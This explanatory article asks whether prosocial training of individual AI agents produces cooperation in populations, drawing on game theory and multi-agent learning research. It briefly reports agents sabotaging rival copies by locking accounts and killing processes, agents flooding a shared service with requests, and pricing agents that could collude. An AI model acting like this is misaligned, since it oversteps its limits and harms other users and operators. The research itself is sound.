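# Does training AI agents individually to be prosocial make populations of them cooperate?

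## What do "prosocial training" and "cooperation in a population" mean?

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for a person or an organisation with little supervision, and most are now built on large language models. Developers mostly train and test them one at a time, but after release the agents share websites, markets and computing services with agents that work for other people. Prosocial training means training an individual agent to give weight to the interests of others, and is one way to prepare it for this shared environment. Training each agent this way may not make a population of them cooperate, because the result for a group also depends on how its members' choices combine.

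Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a simple case in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Many assistants, each working for a different user, send requests to one online service with limited capacity. An assistant can send as many requests as possible to finish its user's job sooner, or send fewer and leave room for the others. If too many assistants send as many as possible, the service slows down for everybody. The assistants are anonymous to one another, have no channel for agreeing on a norm, and act too fast and too often for users to approve each request. Every user may get poor service even if each assistant does well on any test of that assistant alone.

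Something close to this happened in an experiment in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Agents were asked to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

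In a real case from March 2025, automated crawlers collecting data to train language models overloaded SourceHut, a small code-hosting site. SourceHut (2025) logged 168.5 hours of downtime and resolved the incident with a filter that makes a visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle. In June 2026 crawlers got past the usual defences, and SourceHut (2026) switched off a large part of its web service to keep the rest running. These crawlers were cruder than AI assistants, and nobody had trained them to be considerate. The episodes are evidence that programs that overuse a shared service can disrupt it, but they don't tell us how prosocial agents would behave.

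### The prisoner's dilemma and its relatives

Game theorists call the assistants' situation a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, where two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player cooperates by taking the action that helps the group but lowers their own payoff, and defects by taking the selfish one. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

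| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Either way, A gets one unit more by defecting. B can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. It is the only one in this game, since either player could leave mutual cooperation and raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) point out in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* that if agents learning independently by trial and error settle on fixed strategies, those strategies form a Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium may not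 be a good one. When the same players meet repeatedly and can react to what happened before, mutual cooperation can also be an equilibrium.

Researchers compare group outcomes using social welfare, the sum of all agents' payoffs. In the table, it is 4 if both agents cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. Willis and colleagues rescale such sums so that the lowest possible total is 0 and the highest is 1, which would turn these totals into 1, 0.5 and 0. Social welfare doesn't depend on how the payoffs are divided, so payoffs of 3 and 0 score the same as 1.5 each.

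*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses a more general test. R is each player's payoff when both cooperate, and P is each player's payoff when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T (the "temptation" payoff) and the cooperator gets S (the "sucker" payoff). A game is a dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if players have at least one of two motives for defecting: greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The condition 2R > T + S ensures that players do better by cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. The prisoner's dilemma has both greed and fear. Real agents often have unequal stakes, so *Fairness over Equality* (2026) writes the conditions separately for each player.

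Another common game in this literature is the public goods game. Each player either keeps one unit or puts it into a pot, which is multiplied and shared equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. Players who keep their unit but share in what others contribute are free-riding. Willis and colleagues double the pot. With four players, each gets 2 if all contribute and 1 if none do, but a single free-rider gets 2.5 while the three contributors get 1.5. Free-riding is much more tempting in larger groups, because a contributor gets back half of its own unit among four players but only one thirty-second of it among 64.

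In the common pool resource game, players harvest something that regrows, such as a forest or a fishery. In Willis and colleagues' version, with four players and a full stock of 16, a restrained player takes 2 in the first round and a greedy one takes 4. If all four are restrained, half the stock is left and it grows back to 16, so they can carry on like this for all 20 rounds. If all four are greedy, they get 4 each in the first round and nothing after that.

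"Cooperation in a population" can mean how often agents cooperate or how well the group does, and a result on one need not hold for the other. The two can differ in the collective risk dilemma. In this game, the group averts a disaster if enough players contribute, and everyone then gets a benefit of 2. Players that don't contribute keep their own unit. If four players need two contributors, total welfare is highest when exactly two contribute, because a third would give up a unit for nothing, and lowest when exactly one does. A population of agents that always contribute would therefore cooperate 100% of the time but fall short of the best possible welfare.

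In a stag hunt, two players each choose between hunting a stag, which works only if both hunt, and foraging for mushrooms, which is safe. In one version, each player gets 2 from a joint hunt, 1 from foraging whatever the other does, and 0 from hunting alone. The game has two Nash equilibria, both hunting and both foraging, and a player should hunt only if it thinks the other will hunt with a probability of at least one half. The game has fear without greed, so it passes the test of Leibo and colleagues but fails the stricter definition of a social dilemma given above, because nobody gains by betraying a partner who hunts. Success in a stag hunt should therefore count for less than success in a prisoner's dilemma, since the agents only had to trust their partners enough to hunt and were never tempted to exploit them.

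All of these games reduce cooperation to a choice between two actions. Leibo and colleagues instead built games that unfold over time and space. In Gathering, two players move around a grid and collect apples worth 1 each. Either can fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival for a while. Whether a player is peaceful or aggressive depends on its whole policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions from what it observes, rather than on any single move. To check that the game was a dilemma, the researchers matched peaceful and aggressive policies against one another and tabulated the scores as above. Selfish learners became more aggressive when apples were scarce. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey, and both earn a reward if both are close by at the capture. Both games were prisoner's dilemmas according to their score tables, but a change to the environment that encouraged cooperation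 in one could discourage it in the other, so the tables don't capture everything that affects whether agents learn to cooperate.

### How to make an agent prosocial

The most direct method is to change the reward from which the agent learns. Peysakhovich and Lerer define a prosocial agent by the formula

U_i = (1 − α)R_i + αR_j

where R_i is the agent's own reward, R_j its partner's and α the level of prosociality. At α = 0 the agent is selfish, at 0.5 it values both rewards equally, and at 1 it cares only about its partner. It is often handier to speak of the weight on others, w: how much the agent values one unit of another's payoff compared with one unit of its own. In this formula w = α/(1 − α), so α = 0.5 means w = 1 and α = 1/3 means w = 0.5. An agent with w = 1 values mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma at 4 and exploiting its partner at 3, so it no longer wants to defect;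 how much less than full weight would do depends on the game.

The method suits simulations, where the researcher can give the learner the other player's reward as a number. An assistant on the open internet has no such number for the users of other assistants. It also matters who does the training. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) doubt that modifying agents' objectives will help much when private, self-interested companies develop the agents independently.

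A developer can do something similar with a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further. The model plays games or answers dilemmas, the developer scores its choices by a moral or cooperative standard, and the training makes high-scoring choices more likely. The score might be the group's total payoff, or a penalty each time the model defects against a partner who has just cooperated. These scores encourage different choices, since a model trained with the penalty may still defect against a partner who has just defected.

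General safety training is broader and vaguer. The developer describes how the model should behave and trains it towards that description, as with Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026). The document distinguishes the model's principals, on whose behalf it acts, from other parties whose interests it should only take into account. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. Claude should therefore give other parties' interests some weight, but clearly less than its principals' interests, and the document doesn't specify how much. This training is partly prosocial, but it also covers a great deal about helpfulness, honesty and safety. Most of it concerns how a model treats people, not how it behaves among thousands of other agents.

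Prompting is a rough stand-in for training, since it tells a model how to behave without changing the model. The same instruction can also produce quite different dispositions. Willis and colleagues asked three models to write game strategies, each in the spirit of one word. The prosocial set used "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" and "prosocial", and the selfish set used four words such as "selfish" and "opportunistic". The models then turned each strategy into code, and the researchers ran the code for the public goods game against every possible history of opponents' moves in a short four-player game. Claude Haiku 4.5's prosocial strategies cooperated 68% of the time, GPT-5.4 Mini's 67% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's only 39%. In the common pool game, all three models' "collective" strategies were closer to the selfish set than to the strategies for the other three prosocial words.

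### What each kind of evidence can support

Prompting agents to be prosocial can show how a group behaves once its members have that disposition, or the model's version of it, but not whether training could produce the disposition or whether it would persist when a user asks for the opposite. Willis and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the effect of prosocial training to future work. Experiments that change the reward do test training, but the learners are usually small networks in small games.

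Studies of general-purpose models instead test how the agents people can already use behave in groups. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software company. The teams did better at the business goals but followed the ethical specifications less closely. This does not prove that prosocial training fails in groups, because the models had general safety training and the members of each team worked for one organisation, so no agent had to choose between its own client and somebody else's.

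*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) surveys studies in which apparently aligned agents (agents that act as their developers or users intend) do badly as a group. What counts as "aligned" varies from study to study, and no study first proved that each agent was fully aligned when working alone. Some of the collective failures may therefore be individual flaws that appeared only in a group. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) makes the stronger claim that an agent can match its specification perfectly and still take part in collective harm. The prisoner's dilemma shows that this is possible. If the specification is to get the most for one's own user, two agents that follow it perfectly get 1 each, less than if both had cooperated. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens with real agents, whose specifications are less narrow.

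The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* gives several reasons to distrust cooperation in toy games. The games are too simple to generalise from. Language models react to the wording of a scenario as well as to its payoffs, and their training data probably contains many examples of the prisoner's dilemma. They may also detect that they are being tested. And a model that is bad at pursuing goals can look cooperative because it failed to work out that defecting would increase its payoff. The foundation therefore distinguishes an agent's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do).

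The worry that agents pursue goals weakly has become outdated fastest. In another of its 2026 experiments, Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program in three different programming languages, without telling them about each other. All the models it tested began to sabotage their rivals, for instance by locking accounts or running scripts that repeatedly killed the others' processes, so these agents were persistent. The other objections still hold, and they apply to defection in a toy game as much as to cooperation.

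### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Groups of agents fail in different ways, and more concern for others would not prevent all of these failures. Hammond and colleagues sort the failures by whether the agents share an objective and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to coordinate their actions to achieve it. Hammond's team fine-tuned one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this fine-tuning failed in 2 of 40. The fine-tuned models lacked a common convention. They had the same goal of letting the vehicle through, so giving more weight to each other's interests would not have helped.

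Conflict is the failure that occurs among agents whose goals differ but overlap. Hammond and colleagues use the word for any outcome in such a setting that could be better for some agent without being worse for any other, so it does not require hostility. The overloaded job queue and mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma both count. Prosocial training is most obviously useful here, because the failure comes from each agent giving little weight to the others' losses.

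Collusion is cooperation that no one outside the group wants, such as when the pricing agents of rival shops keep prices high together. Agents that care about one another could make collusion worse.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They do not expect this of conflict and collusion, where the agents' objectives work against the desired result and more capable agents may do more damage.

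### Whose welfare counts?

Collusion is a failure only if someone outside the group matters. In a simulated game, the payoffs belong to the agents, and only their sum counts. For deployed agents, the payoffs usually stand for what their principals want. Hammond and colleagues use "welfare" in that sense, to mean how far a group of agents achieves its objectives, and they explicitly distinguish it from wellbeing. Deployed agents can also affect outsiders, who have no agent in the game.

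Whether cooperation is good can depend on whose welfare counts. Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma are the pricing agents of two shops, and "cooperate" means keeping the price up. The shops get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if they compete. High prices cost the customers 3 in total, and competition costs them nothing. Cooperation gives the shops a total of 4, compared with 2 from competition, but including the customers' loss reduces the total for cooperation to 1. An agent trained to put weight on "others" will therefore act well or badly here depending on whether its developer meant to include the customers.

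Concern for outsiders can also put those who act on it at a disadvantage. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a hundred fishing boats hear a radio warning of whales. Ninety turn back, some out of pity and some for fear of a fine, and come home empty. The other ten carry on and come home with a catch. On the next trip, the ninety captains will know what the ten earned and may be less willing to turn back.

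## If every agent cares about the others, should we expect cooperation?

The case most favourable to prosocial training is one in which it has worked on every agent. Suppose that all of them give the same weight w to everybody else's payoff, so that each tries to maximise

U_i = own payoff + w × (sum of the others' payoffs)

At w = 1, such an agent tries to maximise social welfare. In some games, a modest w makes every agent cooperate whatever the others do. In others, the group can end up with a bad outcome even at w = 1, because the agents also need to trust one another or agree on who does what, and caring about one another doesn't ensure either.

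### How much weight is enough

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. If B cooperates, A values cooperating at 2 + 2w and defecting at 3, so it prefers to cooperate when w > 1/2. If B defects, A values cooperating at 3w and defecting at 1 + w, which gives the same threshold. Above it, cooperation is a dominant strategy, meaning it is A's best choice whatever B does. A doesn't have to trust B, meet B again or know B's plans. But A will also keep cooperating with a partner that defects every time, so selfish agents can exploit it.

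The figure is one half because A loses one unit by cooperating and B gains two, so A cooperates if it values B's two units more than its own one. More generally, an agent makes a sacrifice if w times the others' gain exceeds its own loss. With w = 0.1, it helps whenever the others gain more than ten times what it gives up.

Both conditions give the same threshold here because defecting gains A one unit whatever the other agent does. In another common version of the game, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. A now cooperates with a cooperator only if 3 + 3w > 5, or w > 2/3, but it cooperates with a defector if 5w > 1 + w, or w > 1/4. Two agents with w = 1/2 would therefore each cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator. In a pure equilibrium, where each agent makes one definite choice, one cooperates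 and the other defects. Their combined payoff is 5, which is more than the 2 from mutual defection but less than the 6 from mutual cooperation.

The same reasoning works for the public goods game, with n players and a pot that grows by a factor of k. A contributor gets back k/n of its unit, so contributing costs it 1 − k/n. Each of the other n − 1 players gains k/n. The agent contributes if

w × (n − 1) × k/n > 1 − k/n

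which simplifies to

w > (n − k) / (k(n − 1))

With k = 2, the threshold is 1/3 for 4 players, 0.467 for 16 and 0.498 for 256, and it never exceeds 1/2. A contributor in a large group gets back almost none of its unit, but its contribution reaches more players, and an agent that adds up everyone's gains includes theirs.

The result looks very different if the developer rewards the agent with a mix of its own payoff and the group's average:

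U_i = (1 − β) × own payoff + β × group mean

Contributing lowers the agent's own payoff by (n − k)/n and raises the group mean by (k − 1)/n. The agent therefore contributes if β(k − 1) > (1 − β)(n − k), or

β > (n − k) / (n − 1)

With k = 2, an agent contributes only if β, the share it gives to the mean payoff, exceeds 2/3 in a group of 4 or 0.996 in a group of 256. The threshold rises because taking the mean divides everyone's payoff by n, not because the game is harder. A fixed β therefore represents less concern for each person as the group grows. In a group of 4, an agent with β = 0.7 gives each other player's payoff a weight of w = 0.37 relative to its own, and it contributes. In a group of 256, w falls to 0.009 and the agent free-rides. A developer who tested such agents only in small groups would miss the free-riding in large ones.

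Larger groups can also make cooperation easier. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) analyses an n-player prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises every other player's by b. The threshold is w = c/(b(n − 1)). With c = 1 and b = 2, it falls from 1/2 for two players to 1/6 for four and about 0.002 for 256. Publishing a fix that any number of agents can use has this structure. Holding back a request on a crowded service is closer to the public goods game, because it frees the same amount of capacity however many others are waiting.

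It also matters whom each agent affects. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) study agents that commit to giving away part of their rewards, and calculate the most each can keep if cooperation is to be a dominant strategy. In one three-player game, a cooperator loses 1 unit and gives the other two players 1.5 each. Players can keep at most 3/5 of their rewards, for example by giving 1/5 to each of the others. In a second game, a cooperator instead gives all 3 units to the next player in a circle. The limit is still 3/5 if everyone has to share equally with everyone, but rises to 3/4 if each player gives only to the one whose choice affects it. Under this kind of sharing, giving a share to an agent that has no influence over the giver does nothing to encourage cooperation.

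All these thresholds assume that an agent can compare payoffs on a common scale. Multiplying everyone's payoffs by the same number doesn't affect an agent's choice, but misjudging one agent's payoffs can. If A has w = 0.8 but underestimates B's payoffs by half, it acts as if w = 0.4 and defects in the first prisoner's dilemma. Agents in a simulation are given the correct payoffs, but an assistant has to guess things like how much a delay matters to a stranger.

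### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer extend the idea of a threshold to any game. They add α times the social welfare to each player's own payoff, and define the selfishness level as the smallest α at which some outcome that maximizes social welfare is also a pure Nash equilibrium. (Strictly, it is the infimum, since in a few artificial games the condition holds just above the limit but not at it.) Social welfare includes the player's own payoff, so that payoff counts 1 + α times while everyone else's counts α times, which gives w = α/(1 + α). The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 has a selfishness level of 1, or w = 1/2.

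Apt and Schäfer calculate the selfishness level by starting from the group's best outcome and considering every way one player could gain by deviating from it. They divide each gain by the resulting fall in social welfare, and the largest ratio is the selfishness level. If the group has several best outcomes, they find the largest ratio for each and take the smallest of these. By this measure, a game is difficult if a player can gain a lot while only slightly reducing social welfare.

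In some games that ratio has no upper limit, and the selfishness level is infinite. One is matching pennies, where one player wins whatever the other loses. Social welfare is always zero, so adding a multiple of it to the payoffs changes nothing, and the game has no pure equilibrium to begin with. (If the players may choose at random, an equilibrium exists and the level drops to zero.)

A more important case is their version of the tragedy of the commons. Each player takes a fraction s of a resource, and if the total taken is t, the player gets s(1 − t), or nothing once t exceeds 1. Social welfare is t(1 − t), which is highest at t = 1/2. If a player takes slightly more from there, their own payoff rises in proportion to the extra amount, while social welfare falls only with the square of that amount. So for any w below 1, a small enough amount of overuse is worth it to the player.

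In this game, partial concern prevents most of the damage even though the selfishness level is infinite. The level measures what it takes to reach the exact optimum, and agents can get close to it with much less. Setting the derivative of each agent's utility to zero shows that agents with weight w settle on a total take of n/(n + 1 + w(n − 1)). Four selfish agents achieve 64% of the best possible welfare, and four with w = 1/2 achieve 95%. With 256 agents, the figures are under 2% and 89%.

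Partial concern for the other player isn't enough in Bertrand competition, in which two firms set prices and the cheaper one makes all the sales. At equal prices they split the profit. By undercutting very slightly, a firm takes its rival's half while total profit barely changes, so it will undercut if it values its own profit even a little more than its rival's. The price therefore stays at cost for any weight w below 1 on the rival's profit. Apt and Schäfer give this game an infinite selfishness level, but they count only the two firms' profits as social welfare. The optimum their firms fail to reach is a monopoly price, so customers are better off when the firms don't reach it.

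### Trust

A low selfishness level does not guarantee a good outcome either. In a stag hunt, the level is zero because the best outcome is already an equilibrium for selfish players, but they may well reach a worse outcome.

Suppose that two players get 4 each if both hunt stag, that hunting hare always pays 3, and that a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Let q be the probability, in A's view, that B will hunt stag. A selfish A expects 4q from stag and 3 from hare, so it hunts stag only if q is at least 3/4. With weight w on B's payoff, the comparison becomes

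- stag: q(4 + 4w) + (1 − q)(3w)
- hare: 3q + (1 − q)(3 + 3w)

The first is at least as large as the second if q ≥ 3/(4(1 + w)). The required confidence falls to 1/2 at w = 1/2 and to 3/8 at w = 1. A caring agent takes the risk more readily because it gives weight to what its partner would lose by hunting stag alone. This should help agents that start out unsure about each other, and it fits Peysakhovich and Lerer's experiments, in which prosocial learners did better at stag hunts than selfish ones.

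If both players expect each other to hunt hare, however, full altruism doesn't make them switch to stag. When both hunt hare, they get 6 in total. If A alone switches to stag, A gets nothing and B still gets 3, so the total falls to 3. An agent that cares about B as much as itself has no reason to switch, and neither does one that cares *only* about B, because B gets 3 either way. No value of w removes this equilibrium, but anything that raises q above the threshold would, such as a message, a promise or a history of successful hunts.

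Whether concern can do more than this depends on the details of the game. Willis and colleagues use a stag hunt in which cooperating raises the group's total whatever the partner does. In that game, hunting stag is never the worse choice when each agent gives a third of its rewards to the other. In the first version, an agent that hunts stag alone helps nobody, so concern for its partner gives it no reason to do so.

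Apt and Schäfer make the same point with an even simpler game. Two players get 1 each if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is an equilibrium because neither player can improve the outcome alone, and it stays an equilibrium however large α is. They considered defining their measure so that *every* equilibrium had to be optimal, but found the idea unpromising, partly because games like this one would then have an infinite level.

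### Too many volunteers

Caring about others also doesn't always settle who should make the sacrifice. In the collective risk game described earlier, each player who contributes gives up one unit, and everyone gets 2 if at least two of the four players contribute.

| Contributors | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 |

Altruism, in the sense of a high w, does not explain why four agents that always contribute fall 2 units short of the best total. If two others are contributing, an agent that wants to maximise the group's total keeps its unit. If exactly one other is contributing, even a selfish agent joins in, because it gives up 1 unit and gets 2. If nobody else is contributing, a single unit achieves nothing. For every w, the only pure equilibria are those in which nobody contributes or exactly two agents do.

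Fully altruistic agents lack a way to decide which two of them should contribute. Suppose they are anonymous and cannot communicate, so that each can only contribute with some probability p. The expected total is highest at p ≈ 0.77, where it is about 8.6. About three of them contribute on average, and the group still fails about 4% of the time. Over-contributing is sensible insurance against too few volunteers, but the group still loses 1.4 units out of 10 through lack of coordination, all of which a rota would recover.

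Language models also over-contribute in games of this kind, though not necessarily for as good a reason. In a study of hundreds of agents, Willis and colleagues set the threshold at half the group. When they mixed a model's prosocially prompted strategies with its selfish ones, welfare was highest with roughly half of each, and groups of mostly prosocial strategies contributed too much.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five general-purpose models without any such instruction. Six copies of a model start with 40 units each, and each copy contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p. The group does best by contributing nothing when p is below 1/2, and by reaching exactly 120 when p is above 1/2. As in the smaller game, nobody contributing is an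 equilibrium whenever p is below 1. Groups of Grok 4.20 reached the target every time but still lost 80% of the payoff they could have had, mainly because they kept contributing after the pool reached 120.

Four of the five models also contributed when the risk was zero. Contributing then protects nobody, so concern for the group can't explain it. At zero risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 18 units on average with neutral wording, but only 0.3 when Huynh and colleagues added that only its own cash mattered. Grok's contributions hardly changed. The prompt did not display the running total, so some of the overpayment may be due to bad arithmetic. Either way, the models seem to have been contributing their share out of habit, which looks the same as concern for others until the payoffs change.

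### The price of anarchy

Since a game can have both good and bad equilibria, computer scientists often measure the best and the worst. The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. If the best arrangement has a total delay of 10 minutes and the worst equilibrium has a delay of 25, the price of anarchy is 2.5. For games with payoffs instead of costs, the ratio is inverted. In both cases, a ratio of 1 means the equilibrium is as good as the best possible outcome.

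In *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) worked out how altruism affects the worst case in several families of games. Each agent minimises (1 − α) times its own cost plus α times the total cost, so α is the same as w.

- In a *linear congestion game*, agents choose sets of resources, such as roads or servers, and the delay on each grows in a straight line with the number of users.
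- In a *cost-sharing game*, the users of a facility split its fixed cost equally.
- In a *valid utility game*, agents choose resources whose combined value has diminishing returns, and each agent earns at least what it adds to the total.
- In a *symmetric singleton congestion game*, every agent picks one resource from the same list. The figures below are for linear delays and pure equilibria.

| Worst-case ratio | w = 0 | w = 1/2 | w = 1 |
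|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congestion | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Cost-sharing, n agents | n | 2n | no limit |
| Valid utility | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Symmetric singleton congestion | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

The formulas are (5 + 4w)/(2 + w) for linear congestion, n/(1 − w) for cost-sharing and 4/(3 + w) for symmetric singleton congestion. Caragiannis and colleagues proved the two congestion bounds for pure equilibria. Chen and colleagues extended the linear bound to other kinds of stable behaviour, including that of agents that keep learning until, on average, no single fixed choice would have served them better.

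The cost-sharing result is the strangest, but a small example shows how it happens. Ten agents share a facility that costs 20, so each pays 2. Each agent gives the others' costs half the weight of its own (w = 1/2). An equally good facility costs 1 in total. An agent that moves there alone saves 1, but the other nine must now pay 20 between them instead of 18. At half weight, their extra 2 cancels the agent's saving, so it has no reason to move. All ten can therefore keep paying a total of 20 for something they could have for 1. Selfish agents would move, because each would halve its own bill.

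Reluctance to leave others paying more sometimes helps the group. Suppose that one agent can use only a facility costing 6, and a second can either share it, splitting the cost equally, or use its own for 1. Sharing costs 6 in total, while using separate facilities costs 7. A selfish second agent leaves because it then pays 1 instead of 3, which raises the first agent's cost from 3 to 6. With w above 2/3, the second agent stays and the group saves 1. Concern for those left behind therefore makes more outcomes stable, both good and bad.

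In valid utility games, some improvements need two agents to move at once. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the group's value is the number of different items covered. The first agent can cover item 1 or item 2, and the second can cover item 1 or nothing. If the first covers item 1 and the second covers nothing, the total is 1. Even if both agents care only about the total, neither can raise it by moving alone, although together they could cover both items.

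A worst case of 3 guarantees that, in every linear congestion game, fully altruistic agents that have reached an equilibrium face at most three times the lowest possible delay. Chen and colleagues also give a game in which the delay is that large. But the worst game for altruists need not be the worst for egoists, so the rise from 2.5 to 3 doesn't mean that making the agents on a given network more altruistic will slow them down. The bounds also don't measure how often agents end up in the worst equilibrium. For the best equilibrium, the upper limit on delay in linear congestion games falls from 2 times the optimum to 1 as w goes from 0 to 1. For ten agents sharing costs, the upper limit on cost falls from 2.9 times the optimum to 1. Altruists therefore have better outcomes available to them, but they also have a greater need for some way of reaching them.

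In symmetric singleton games, altruism brings the worst-case ratio of total delay to the lowest possible total delay down to 1 only when agents have settled on definite choices. If ten agents each choose one of ten identical servers at random, no server looks better than another to any of them, however altruistic they are. Choosing at random is therefore an equilibrium, and its expected total delay is 19, compared with 10 if each agent had its own server.

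The worst cases also tend to involve a few agents with a large effect on one another. According to *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (Bilò, 2013), Chen and Kempe found that the price of anarchy falls as altruism rises in traffic made up of infinitely many players, each with a negligible effect. Thousands of assistants sending small requests to one service look more like that traffic than like ten agents splitting a bill, so the theory gives more reason to expect that concern for others would help them.

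### Populations that mix altruists and egoists

So far every agent has had the same w, but developers will train their agents differently. *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hoefer and Skopalik, 2009) shows that a population with different values of w may never reach a stable state. Its example has two identical resources, three egoists (w = 0) and one altruist (w = 1). A resource's delay is 4 with one user, 8 with two, 9 with three and 11 with four.

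With two agents on each resource, everyone waits 8 and the total is 32. The altruist moves because a split of three and one would lower the total to 3 × 9 + 4 = 31. An egoist on the crowded resource now waits 9 and would wait only 8 on the other, so it moves too. That restores the even split, and the altruist moves again. No pure equilibrium exists. Four egoists would have stayed at the even split, and four altruists would have stayed at three and one.

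The cycle itself does little harm. The total alternates between 32 and 31, so the mixed group does no worse than four egoists unless the moves themselves do harm. But the group's behaviour is harder to predict, and guarantees that cover only settled behaviour don't apply to it. The example also depends on an unusual pattern of delays, in which the second user adds 4 and the third only 1. Hoefer and Skopalik prove that when delays grow linearly with the number of users, a pure equilibrium always exists for any mixture of altruists and egoists, and agents will reach one if they keep making improvements one at a time.

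That guarantee covers agents that differ in how much they care but treat all the others alike, and it can fail when they care about some agents more than others. Bilò shows that linear congestion games still have pure equilibria if any two agents value each other equally and no agent values another above itself. If either condition fails, some games with only three players have no pure equilibrium. Even when equilibria exist, the worst-case cost rises to 17/3 (about 5.7) times the lowest possible, compared with 2.5 times for egoists and 3 times for agents that care about everyone equally. This worst case can occur even if agents simply care fully about some players and not at all about the rest, as a company's agents would if they looked after one another and ignored everybody else.

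## What happened when reinforcement learning agents were rewarded for others' gains?

Game theorists can calculate which choices are stable for agents with a given concern for others, but an agent still has to learn to make those choices. Reinforcement learning gives the cleanest test of whether it will. The agent starts by acting more or less at random, receives a number (the reward) for what it does, and gradually shifts toward actions that earned more than it expected. If researchers add other agents' rewards to that number, they know exactly how prosocial the training is, which nobody knows for a language model.

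### Why independent learners drift to defection

An independent learner adjusts only its own behaviour and treats all other agents as part of its surroundings. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, defecting earns an agent more whatever its partner does, so two such learners tend to defect more often as they gain experience. Each defection lowers the partner's reward by two units, but the defector's own reward doesn't include that loss. As both defect more often, both earn less, but each learner treats the drop as a change in its surroundings, and defecting still earns it more than cooperating would.

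Remembering the last round doesn't necessarily lead selfish agents to cooperate. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024), standard selfish learners settled on mutual defection in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, even though each could see the previous round and so could have learned to reward cooperation and punish defection.

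Longer games add a problem of timing, which Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) call temporal credit assignment in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Selfish behaviour is rewarded immediately, but the harm it does comes later. An agent that fishes learns right away that catching fish brings a reward. To learn restraint, it has to connect an empty lake with its own fishing hundreds of steps earlier, when several other agents were fishing too.

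### Stag hunts, and what one prosocial agent can do

Learners can also fail in stag hunts. Peysakhovich and Lerer used the version described earlier, with 2 each for a joint hunt and 1 for foraging, but varied the lone hunter's payoff, g, to make hunting more or less risky. A selfish agent that expects its partner to hunt with probability p should hunt if

p ≥ (1 − g) / (2 − g)

The threshold is 1/2 when g = 0 and 3/4 when g = −2. If an agent has some doubt about its partner, it forages. The partner sees this and becomes more doubtful, and the pair ends up foraging permanently.

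Peysakhovich and Lerer then trained agents with full weight on their partner's payoffs (w = 1, or α = 0.5 in their formula). As in the stag hunt analysed earlier, this halves the threshold, so it stays below 1/2 however badly a lone hunter fares. A prosocial agent that starts with no idea what its partner will do therefore tries hunting. If the partner notices soon enough, it starts hunting too, but if the prosocial agent first loses confidence that its partner will hunt, both forage.

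The researchers trained many pairs from random starting points. Making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial, though it did not guarantee a good outcome. It also raised that agent's own long-run payoff, so even a developer who cares only about its own agent could have a reason to train it this way.

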